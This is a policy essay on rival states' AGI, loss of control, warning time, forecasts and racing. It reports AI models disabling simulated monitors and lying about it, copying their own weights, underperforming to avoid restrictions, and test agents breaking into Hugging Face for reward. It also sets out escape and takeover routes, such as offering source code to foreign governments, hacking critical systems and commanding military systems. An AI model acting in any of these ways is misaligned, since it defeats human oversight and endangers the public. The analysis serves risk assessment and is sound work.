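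### Whether an uncontrolled system would be weaker

A government that dominates its neighbors relies on much more than AI. Soldiers follow its orders, factories fill its contracts, and most of its citizens accept or at least tolerate its authority. An AGI that has escaped control can't count on any of this support. Its builder will try to shut it down, and other governments have good reason to help. The AGI may then be far weaker than when it worked for the state, in which case a rival that loses control of its AGI has partly disarmed itself.

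If Fearon is right that a weapon design is of little use without the industry to produce it, this objection is especially serious. A state with AGI already has an arms industry, while an escaped AGI would have to build one, steal one or do without.

By the time a state loses control of its AGI, it may already have given the system what it needs to be dangerous. A military-grade AGI already has some connection to its state's military work, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect such connections to deepen until a country could not remove AI from its military without endangering its own security. They imagine this happening through a series of small decisions, each saving time or money. By the time anyone found that the system was acting against orders, it might be directing air defenses, scheduling repairs and writing the instructions that soldiers receive. Soldiers could serve a rogue AI without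 ever agreeing to, simply by following what looked like ordinary orders.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence on AI risks, describes three features of the setting in which an AI system works: how important the systems it touches are, what resources and channels it can reach, and what it has permission to do. These features help show how exposed a state would be if an AGI went wrong. An AGI that could choose targets and fire on them would have far more power if it went wrong than one that only translated intercepted messages for an analyst, even if both ran on the same model.

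War would probably push states to use AI in ways that leave them more exposed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) proposes that conflict makes governments more likely to deploy misaligned AI, or to give it risky powers, where people cannot easily notice a problem or limit the damage. This is only a hypothesis, and it concerns wars that are not between great powers. Still, it is hard to see why the United States and China would be more patient if they were fighting each other.

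What an AGI could inherit in this way is limited. Drones need fuel and spare parts, and the people who supply them would stop once they understood what was happening. A military could also require different people to authorize different actions, so that no single system could both choose a target and fire. An uncontrolled AGI might therefore be very strong at first but weaken quickly, which would make lasting domination difficult. Even so, a few hours could be enough to start a nuclear war.

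The system might also find new supporters. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, who suggested in 2016 that a superintelligence could send copies of its source code to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. One of these governments might accept, and the AI would then have a state behind it again. They also suggest that a superintelligence could gain bargaining power by hacking into critical systems and stealing sensitive information, or persuade individuals to leave it plugged in, though persuading someone to keep it running is much easier than raising an army.

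An uncontrolled AI might not need an army to do great harm. Domination requires holding territory and making people obey, but an engineered disease or a long power grid failure could kill millions even if no one took control afterward. A state considering such an attack has to worry about retaliation and its own population. An AI that had stopped taking orders might have neither concern, so it could do more damage than a stronger state.

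The objection is strongest against an AGI of roughly human ability with few connections to weapons, since it would have to beat its builder with little more than computers. It is weakest if the state has given the AGI command of its forces, or if the AGI is far more capable than people and can gain support on its own. Outsiders therefore have as much reason to care about what a rival allows its AGI to do as about how good the rival's engineers are. They would be considerably safer if the rival kept people in charge of its weapons, even if it made no progress in alignment research.

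### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI announced on July 21 that the two companies were working together on the problem. In August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, published its own investigation.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* lists this incident among recent high-profile cases of loss of control, along with another that AISI reported the same summer. Rendall and colleagues cite the reports on both as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when doing so helps them get a reward.

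Whether the Hugging Face attack counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* defines the term broadly to include autonomous systems whose objectives their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. By that standard the attack looks more like a serious accident, since OpenAI and Hugging Face were treating it as a security incident they could handle. *The Loss of Control Playbook* also excludes mere deviations, but it suggests that some contained deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

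The incident gives the third premise modest support because it shows that AI agents can harm an outside organization while their developer is still testing them. A rival's AGI might likewise do damage abroad before the rival decided to use it.

The attack does not show what a military AGI would do. The agents were not AGI, commanded no weapons, and had no authority over people. Rendall and colleagues believe the agents broke rules to obtain a reward, which is different from making a bid for power, but a military system that cheated to meet its objectives could still be dangerous. We also can't tell from one attack how often such attacks happen.

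### Laboratory studies and expert opinion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February before these incidents, concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would make it possible. It judged that loss of control could happen only if a system was able to undermine human control, tended to use that ability, and was working somewhere that gave it the chance.

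In experiments, some AI models have acted in ways that could undermine human control, but the behavior was rudimentary, and the models usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs," some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model that had the opportunity copied what it had been led to believe were its own code and weights to new servers. Other models did worse on tests of dangerous abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. The models could not reliably complete important steps in copying themselves outside a laboratory, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

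Parts of this assessment are already out of date. The results it shows for tasks related to self-copying come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are old by the standards of late 2026. It also found that AI agents reliably failed at longer tasks, but noted that the length of task they could handle had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that rate, it would have doubled again by September. Working for longer is one of the abilities that models lacked in the February assessment, though having it doesn't necessarily mean a model can escape.

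*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) likewise states that evidence of these abilities is growing but that they remain insufficient for a loss of control. However, it takes that judgment from the international report, so the judgment is not a second opinion or an assessment of the events of July.

Uuk and colleagues assessed the quality of experimental evidence from 19 studies on eight properties that might contribute to a loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the property, whether it covered the property's full scope, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote. The team concluded overall that loss of control is "weakly plausible," which describes the strength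 and direction of the evidence rather than a probability.

Deception, the subject of seven assessments, had the strongest support, though it remains unclear whether the models were pursuing goals or imitating patterns under artificial instructions. Two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. The evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, which includes knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, mainly because the study with the best methods found against it. Two other studies found in its favor but could not rule out that models were repeating memorized material. The international report, however, found that leading models were beginning to show situational awareness reliably.

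No study scored highly on whether its results would apply in real use. The selection may also have favored alarming results, since the team chose studies partly for their influence and null results attract less attention. Uuk and colleagues note that even this selection supported only a weak conclusion. But their evidence only covers systems up to mid-2025, and they observe that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically. They can't, for example, let an AI try to take over a real power grid to see whether it would. The evidence might therefore remain weak until the danger is serious.

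Surveys of experts are not much more help in choosing a value for *q*. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% of AI researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, whether or not it was superintelligent, which implies that most did not. The question was also about AI that seeks power, and such an AI might fail to get any. Many prominent researchers have signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but people can sign that while thinking the risk is quite small.

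Some sceptics about loss of control cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* think AI will never develop the necessary abilities, and others think monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Whatever monitoring OpenAI had in place did not prevent the Hugging Face attack, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on monitoring. Another suggestion is that a superintelligence would adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers disagree about whether intelligent beings converge on the same moral views, and that a system might understand morality without acting on it.

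Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, we cannot conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues think he is using this to discount the threat, and they reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to imagine before modern medicine. The reply is fair, but it applies equally to dangers that do not exist, so it gives no reason to think this one is likely. Fearon's objection is also weaker against AGI, since an AI that works about as well as a skilled person is not especially hard to picture.

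Almost all of this evidence comes from civilian AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military systems will have the same weaknesses as other AI systems, which seems reasonable if armies build on the same models. A defense ministry might test its systems more strictly than a company does, but it might also give them more dangerous permissions, and it would be less likely to publicly report failures. A government trying to judge whether its rival could control a military AGI would therefore have to rely largely on spies and on the behavior of the rival's commercial products.

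## Whether it is too late to start worrying once AGI exists

The fourth premise is that preparation time, *T*, is longer than warning time, *W*. If so, a government that waits for an unmistakable sign of AGI will be ready *T* − *W* years too late. Waiting then fails if nobody can undo the harm done in those years. If a rival's escaped AI only robbed banks, a government whose defenses were two years late would suffer losses for two years and then recover. It could not recover in the same way from a general takeover, or from a nuclear war that an AI had started by mistake.

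Some precautions also take much longer to prepare than others. Two governments could set up a telephone line for AI accidents within months, but replacing the software that runs a country's hospitals and power stations would take many years. Once AGI exists, it could therefore be too late to start replacing that software even if there is still time to set up the telephone line.

### A rule for when to start

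Nobody knows *T* or *W* in advance, so a government has to rely on probabilities. A simple rule is to start now if

*p* × *H* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that a rival's AGI arrives within the preparation time, *H* is the harm that being ready would prevent, and *c* is the cost of starting early.

Suppose preparations take six years and cost $1 billion a year. Suppose also that a rival's AGI would do other countries $10 trillion of damage on average, counting the chance that it does none, and that preparing would avert only 2% of this. Then *H* is $200 billion and *c* is $6 billion, so starting now is worthwhile if *p* is above 3%. The figures are invented, but they show that a government can have reason to begin even if it doesn't expect AGI soon and has little confidence in its preparations.

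The rule is crude because AGI might arrive partway through a program, such as in the third year of six. *H* should then count only what the unfinished work would avert. That could be a lot for software security, where every repaired system helps, and nothing for an unsigned treaty. If a precaution works only when complete, starting now rather than *d* years later helps only if AGI arrives between year *T* and year *T* + *d*. Someone certain that AGI was two years away would have no reason to begin a treaty that takes six, and would do better to spend the money on a quicker precaution.

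The cost *c* also covers more than money. Early rules may delay useful products, and alarm about a rival may itself encourage racing.

### What the arrival forecasts imply

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He means the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

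The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date. The institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

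The two groups are forecasting different things, so both could be right. Kokotajlo's milestone concerns one occupation inside one company. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel to agree that it has. An AI company might lay off its programmers in 2028 while AI was still only average at diplomacy. Neither forecast covers military systems or which country will have them.

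Still, we can put rough numbers from each into the rule. An 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with even odds that it arrives by 2050 if it comes at all, implies a chance of about 40% by 2050. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 2% a year and 12% over six years, though the six-year figure would be lower if the experts think AGI is more likely to arrive later in the period. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's date and thinks AGI would follow within a few years might put the six-year chance at 60%. With *H* at $200 billion, the expected benefit of starting is $24 billion on the slow forecast and $120 billion on the fast one, both well above $6 billion. A precaution that cost $50 billion, perhaps because it delayed profitable products, would pass only on the fast forecast. A government can therefore justify cheap preparations without deciding which forecasters are right, but it can't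 justify expensive ones that way.

There are reasons to distrust both figures. Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half in three months, and the first reason the AI Futures Project lists is its switch to a new version of METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. The forecast can therefore move because the measure changed as well as because AI did. As for the slower forecast, the Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

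### The aliens and Mars

Well before such forecasts were common, people were arguing about whether it was too early to worry. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and colleagues imagined a superior alien civilization sending word that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on, yet was treating AI in more or less this way. Russell, a computer scientist, reused the story in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). As TIME retells it, the aliens email that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

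Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the best-known answer to such worries. In *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 interview on Jezebel, he said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In hundreds of years Mars might be crowded and polluted, with people dying there, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that fear of killer AI was already causing leaders to misallocate resources, when AI would cause real problems such as job losses. He did not want to stop other people studying the question and, according to Fortune (2016), had no objection to committees on it but did not want to sit on one.

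In terms of the rule, Ng thought *p* was close to zero for any plausible preparation time. He also thought *H* was close to zero, because early work would avert nothing, while *c* was real. The claim about *H* is separate from the claim about *p* and could be true even if AGI were near.

Russell argued in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that when to worry about a problem depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem will occur. If astronomers found that a large asteroid would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because they couldn't know in advance how long it would take. He also thought the comparison with Mars was misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. A better comparison would be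 a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

Russell's logic is right, but his examples make it look easier to apply than it is. We can calculate an asteroid's path, and the aliens have given notice, so in both cases *p* is close to one. We have no arrival date for AGI. The aliens are also coming whatever anyone does, whereas people could in principle stop building AGI, although one country can't make that decision for its rival.

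Ng's estimate of hundreds or perhaps thousands of years now looks much too long, since even the slower of the two forecasts above has a median around the middle of this century. But even a long wait would not have settled whether to worry early. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review to another sceptic, argues that a catastrophic risk should not be ignored merely because most experts think it is more than 25 years away.

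Ng's claim that early work is useless is harder to dismiss. More than 8,000 people have signed a Future of Life Institute open letter stating that people can now pursue concrete research on making AI robust and beneficial. But research that can be done now will not necessarily help when AGI arrives. Ng has not changed his mind. In a later written statement to a US Senate forum, he compared AI to electricity and the internet and called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped."

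### Whether there will be an unmistakable sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that people can't count on the clear, timely signal that would make it sensible to wait. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because people look to one another to see whether it is acceptable to be alarmed, and everyone sees the others looking calm. A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it lets people leave without looking foolish.

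He expects signs that AGI is coming but no unmistakable warning, because somebody will always be able to explain an impressive result as a trick. Chess looked like a test of general intelligence until a computer won at it by methods that were good for little else. Even the people developing a technology may misjudge how close they are. In 1901, two years before he flew, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was 50 years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. Outsiders' estimates are even worse, because the date depends on what the leading project's researchers know, and outsiders know less.

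Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He thought that people who could reliably predict what AI would still be unable to do in ten years should have been able to answer readily about the next two.

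These historical examples are weaker evidence than they look. Yudkowsky chose cases in which people were surprised, and there must be many inventions that really were 50 years away when someone said so, or that never arrived. He admits that people also said "fifty years" when it was true, but his argument only requires that the two situations feel the same to the people in them. A comment on the essay at LessWrong illustrates this with a 20-sided die. Someone waiting for a 1 always expects to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If AGI had a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, a well-informed forecaster would say "20 years on average" every year until it arrived. There would be no warning, yet the chance of it arriving within the next six years would always be 26%.

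AGI is probably not quite like this, since progress toward it leaves traces, unlike rolls of a die. Another commenter replied to Yudkowsky that seeing no sign of AGI in a secret laboratory is still weak evidence that there is none. It may also be possible to create an alarm. People respond to fire alarms partly because they have practiced since childhood, and a third commenter suggested choosing a fairly arbitrary advance and training people to react to it. Governments could similarly agree in advance on what they will do when AI passes a specified test, though they would also have to agree on the test.

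The embarrassment that Yudkowsky described has faded since 2017. It is now respectable to say that AGI may be a few years off, and Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. But people still disagree about whether AI has reached human level, so a government that waits until everyone agrees that AGI exists might still be waiting some years after it arrives. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* article whose title calls the evidence for human-level AI clear, while the median expert in the institute's survey does not expect it until 2050.

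### When a rival builds it

A government has more options if its own laboratories produce a dangerous system than if a rival's do. It can send inspectors, limit what the system may do and, if it acts soon enough, turn off the power. It can do none of this in a rival's laboratory without the rival's consent or sabotage. To prepare for a rival's system, it therefore needs measures that work from outside, such as defenses, intelligence and agreements, and most of these take a long time to put in place.

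Outsiders also get less warning. If the builder can see AGI coming *W* years ahead and keeps this secret for *s* years, they get only *W* − *s* years. With two years' notice and two and a half years of secrecy, they learn of the system six months after it exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. He was right, but most people learned about the bomb from the news of Hiroshima.

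Even good spies might not be able to determine how capable a rival's AI is. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they can count planes or missiles, and that existing methods of assessing its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested, and they sometimes behave differently as a result. If developers have trouble assessing a model they trained, a foreign agency with a stolen document about it will have much more trouble.

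How badly this affects a state depends on whether it is ahead. If Chinese laboratories follow American ones by four to seven months, as comparisons of public models suggest, American officials get some notice of what a Chinese system will soon be able to do from their own country's progress. Chinese officials get no such notice, because an American AGI could be the first in the world, and they would have no comparable system at home to study beforehand. The case for starting early is therefore stronger for the state that is behind, and stronger still for countries with no frontier laboratories.

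Secrecy also has limits, because large AI projects need datacenters that satellites can photograph, and most leading developers sell their models to the public. A military program built on a commercial model would have many of the abilities outsiders had already tested. Outsiders might be able to judge a rival's general level of AI capability fairly well from these clues, but they would not learn what the rival had connected to its weapons.

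### AI doing AI research

The most promising early sign of AGI may be the share of AI research done by AI, since that work would drive an intelligence explosion. Two American developers published measures of it in September 2026. Anthropic reported that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern," a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose what to work on. People had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

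The rise in the share of AI-led work from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but it is hard to predict from this when the share will reach 90%. If the ratio of AI-led to human-led work kept growing at the same pace, the share would pass 90% by February 2027. If the share instead rose by another 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 90% around early 2028. If Claude is bad at the remaining work, such as choosing which problem is worth a year of effort, the share might stop well short of 90%.

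The share is also a poor guide to speed until it is high. Suppose AI did its part of the research instantly and the rest took people as long as before. With AI doing 26% of the work, research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 50% it would go twice as fast, at 90% ten times and at 99% a hundred times. This is a simplification, because AI-led work isn't instant and people can do several things in parallel, but it shows why the warning could be short. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, so a government watching the rate of progress would have little time to react. Watching the share would give more warning, but also more false alarms.

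The figures have other weaknesses. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led the work, and "led" is a matter of judgment. Both companies also benefit if investors and customers think their systems are good at research. Speed is hard to measure directly, too. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that many developers now use AI agents on several tasks at once, which complicates measures based on how long each task takes. A programmer who used to spend two hours on a task might now run four tasks side by side and finish them all in three hours. Each task takes longer, but the programmer completes four tasks in three hours instead of one and a half tasks.

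Despite these problems, such measures are better than waiting for experts to agree that AGI has arrived. A government could require its own companies to report them in a common form. It could not require a rival to do so, and a military laboratory would have strong reason to keep its figures secret.

### The case for waiting

A government that starts early may prepare for the wrong thing. In 2019 Russell thought the danger came from what he called the standard model of AI, in which machines pursue a fixed objective that people have specified, and that researchers had to replace this model. The leading systems of 2026 learn first from enormous amounts of text and only later from rewards. Some of his diagnosis still applies, because developers still find systems obtaining rewards in ways nobody intended. But if a government had spent heavily in 2015 on controlling robots or game-playing programs,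 much of that work would have been of little use for language models.

Researchers may also need advanced models to learn how to control them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons for this, although they argue against racing. First, it is often hard to tell whether results from weaker systems will hold for stronger ones, and many existing techniques probably work only up to a certain level of ability. Second, capable AI might do safety research itself, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both based plans on this idea. If a month of research with a 2030 model is worth a year with a 2026 model, early research is a poor use of money.

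A government may still have reason to act before 2030. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that several of the dangers are political. Better models will not by themselves keep AGI away from people who would misuse it, or prevent the loser of a race from starting a war. Legislatures need time to deliberate and institutions need time to adapt, and more computing power does little to speed up either process. The argument from frontier models is therefore a reason to postpone some technical research, but a much weaker reason to postpone work on laws, secure infrastructure or talks with a rival. The researchers who will study the model of 2030 also need years of training.

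Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a broader reason for patience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them and from people adopting those products across society. They think the later steps will take decades, as they did with electricity, especially where mistakes are dangerous and organizations are cautious. They expect people to see most problems develop and have time to respond. In the terms used here, they think *W* is long because AI gains power over the world only as people adopt it.

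Slow adoption is plausible in hospitals and courts. It is less likely in armed forces that think a rival is getting ahead, because fear may override the caution that keeps adoption slow. AI can also do harm before it is adopted, as when agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face.

They still want governments to act, by reducing uncertainty about AI and strengthening defenses that would make society more resilient to many threats. Much of that counts as early worry. They disagree with Russell mostly about expensive measures aimed specifically at superintelligence.

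### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change its course, but they do not know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In terms of the rule, *c* starts low while *H* is uncertain, and rises as *H* becomes clearer.

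Military AI could follow this pattern. An army that has not yet automated its air defenses can easily require a person to approve each use of force. Once it has dismissed the people who used to do the work and its rival has automated too, the same rule might leave it unable to fight. But an army that adopts the rule early may guard against the wrong failure if, for example, the main danger turns out to be in the software that orders its spare parts.

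Collingridge advised people who know they are ignorant to avoid decisions that would be hard to reverse and to prefer ones they can easily correct when they learn more. For AI, this favors measures such as keeping manual systems in working order and writing rules that lapse unless a legislature renews them. It also weakens the case for waiting, because a temporary rule aimed at the wrong system does limited damage. The advice helps less against a rival, whose decisions may be irreversible for everyone else.

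### Atomic energy before and after 1945

Atomic energy is the obvious test of whether an early warning helps. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, the same year Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine." After physicists announced the discovery of uranium fission in early 1939, Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing results that might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. That April, two German scientists wrote to their war ministry about nuclear explosives.

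Szilard then drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that such a bomb might be possible. The first American grant was $6,000. The government began a serious effort only after British calculations in 1940 and 1941 indicated that a fairly small amount of uranium would be enough for a bomb. The first test took place in July 1945, almost six years after the letter.

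The early warning led the United States to build the bomb before any other country, but it did not lead to international control of the weapon. Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany, the rival that had caused the alarm, had never come close to a bomb, yet the American project continued. That year the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about control before the bomb existed, and they rejected the idea. The Franck Report, in which scientists in Chicago warned of a nuclear arms race, came in June 1945, about five weeks before the first nuclear test. Governments had years to prepare for control and used almost none of that time to do so.

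Their main attempt came afterward, in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, inspect every country and punish violations without any state having a veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with states banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks before working out controls.

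Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its own program while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

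The bomb's existence made agreement harder because the United States had a weapon to give up and the Soviet Union was trying to catch up. Before 1945 neither had a bomb, so they would have bargained from a more equal position. Although the later attempt at agreement failed, Bohr's earlier approach might have failed too. Stalin already knew about the American project from his spies, he distrusted his allies, and he was no more likely to welcome foreign inspectors in 1944 than in 1946.

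States were still able to agree on some limits later. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop most kinds of nuclear testing in 1963, and the Nonproliferation Treaty followed in 1968. By then five countries had tested a bomb. States could try again after the failure of 1946 because no nuclear war had happened in the meantime, so only the first of the two conditions for waiting to fail was met.

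The first problem with comparing AGI to nuclear weapons is that a bomb stays where its owner puts it. The owner's caution gave the world two decades to negotiate. With an AGI outside anyone's control, diplomats would not have that time. If the rival kept control, the comparison would be closer, and late agreements might still be worth something.

Physicists in 1940 could also estimate how much uranium a bomb needed. No one can make an equivalent estimate for AGI, so governments may not get the kind of result that finally moved the US government to act in 1941. Making a bomb required rare material and enormous factories, which inspectors could later look for. Training a frontier model also takes conspicuous datacenters, but a finished model is a file that a thief can copy. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will in the long run let people build superintelligence on widely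 available hardware. Inspecting large datacenters would then stop working, so governments that want to rely on such inspections face another deadline, which may come before or after AGI.

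## Whether a lead buys safety or racing uses it up

The best safety argument for racing is that a lead gives a state time to work out how to control an AGI. A state with no competitor close behind can stop at a dangerous point and test its systems, whereas a state only weeks ahead will be tempted to press on. A government that fears loss of control might therefore want a long lead for itself, or for whichever state it trusts to be careful.

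### The argument for getting ahead

Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that the leading state may need to use part of its lead for safety, which he calls "cashing in" the lead. It might halt for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to be surer that its systems are safe, or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it controllable. A country two years ahead could do either and still be well in front, but a country two months ahead could not. He doubts that a safety treaty would be stable, because cheating on AI could give one side a decisive advantage. He thinks Cold War arms control was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads and so gained little by cheating.

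Dario Amodei of Anthropic came to a related position in stages. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined it. The proposal was mainly meant to protect democracy. Discussing laws to limit AI's dangers in a February 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he called the objection that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct," and looked for a way to have both safety and the lead. By January 2026, as Semafor reported, he wrote that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

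In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slowing down AI development. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn how to align agents was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Slowing down might gain a year or two, which he thought could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each AI company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

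Competition from China limits how far the companies could slow down. Amodei, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writes that if they slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants a lead "as large as possible." Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he hopes to widen it over the next three to five years by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment and preventing model theft. His reason, quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), is the familiar dilemma about a rival's AGI.

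### How much time the lead would buy

The United States' lead is shorter than the year or two Amodei wants. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, so a six-month halt of the kind Aschenbrenner describes would use up nearly all of the lead. Others treat this small lead as a reason to hurry. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and so "every month counts."

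However, a one-month American delay would not necessarily shorten the lead by a month, because Chinese laboratories benefit from American work. According to ChinaTalk, they train on the answers of American models, use methods that American companies have already shown to work, and read about promising techniques. The article estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also predicts that slowing American companies would slow China.

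Let *L* be the lead in months and *f* the fraction of any American delay that passes on to China. The United States could then delay for

*L* / (1 − *f*)

months before China drew level. With a lead of 6.5 months, that is 6.5 months if China doesn't slow at all and 13 months if half of the delay passes on. A two-year delay would require *f* to be about 73%. These figures are probably too generous, because China would have less to copy as it caught up, and because no American government would plan to spend the entire lead.

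The effect of a slowdown on the lead and on safety also depends on how companies slow down. ChinaTalk expects that limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer testing might not shrink the lead at all, since Chinese laboratories would also have to wait for those models. But delaying release does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the company, so it would not prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

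Racing also achieves less if China benefits from American progress. Suppose the United States speeds up and reaches a dangerous level of capability six months sooner than it otherwise would. If half of that gain passes to China, the American lead grows by only three months. Safety researchers lose six months before the dangerous level arrives and gain at most three afterwards. Even if none of the gain passed to China, they would get back at most the six months they lost.

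The exchange could still make sense if a month of research at the critical moment is worth more than two months of it earlier. Amodei's remark about bacteria suggests it might be. A state that would otherwise come second might also accept the exchange because it trusts itself more than its rival.

Export controls avoid this problem because they lengthen the lead by slowing the follower, without bringing the dangerous level closer. Someone could therefore accept Aschenbrenner's argument about leads, favor restrictions on chips, and still oppose racing. The restrictions are hard to maintain, though. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Trump has been open to selling China some of Nvidia's chips, and that if Washington presses harder, Beijing can cut off the rare earths that American weapons need.

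Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doubts that a lead lasts long enough to justify giving up safety for it. His *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A percentage gap can mislead, because scores bunch together as models approach the maximum score on a test, and on the measures above China still trails by about half a year. But American companies keep this lead only by continuing to advance, so a government can't build a lead in 2026 and save it for use in 2030.

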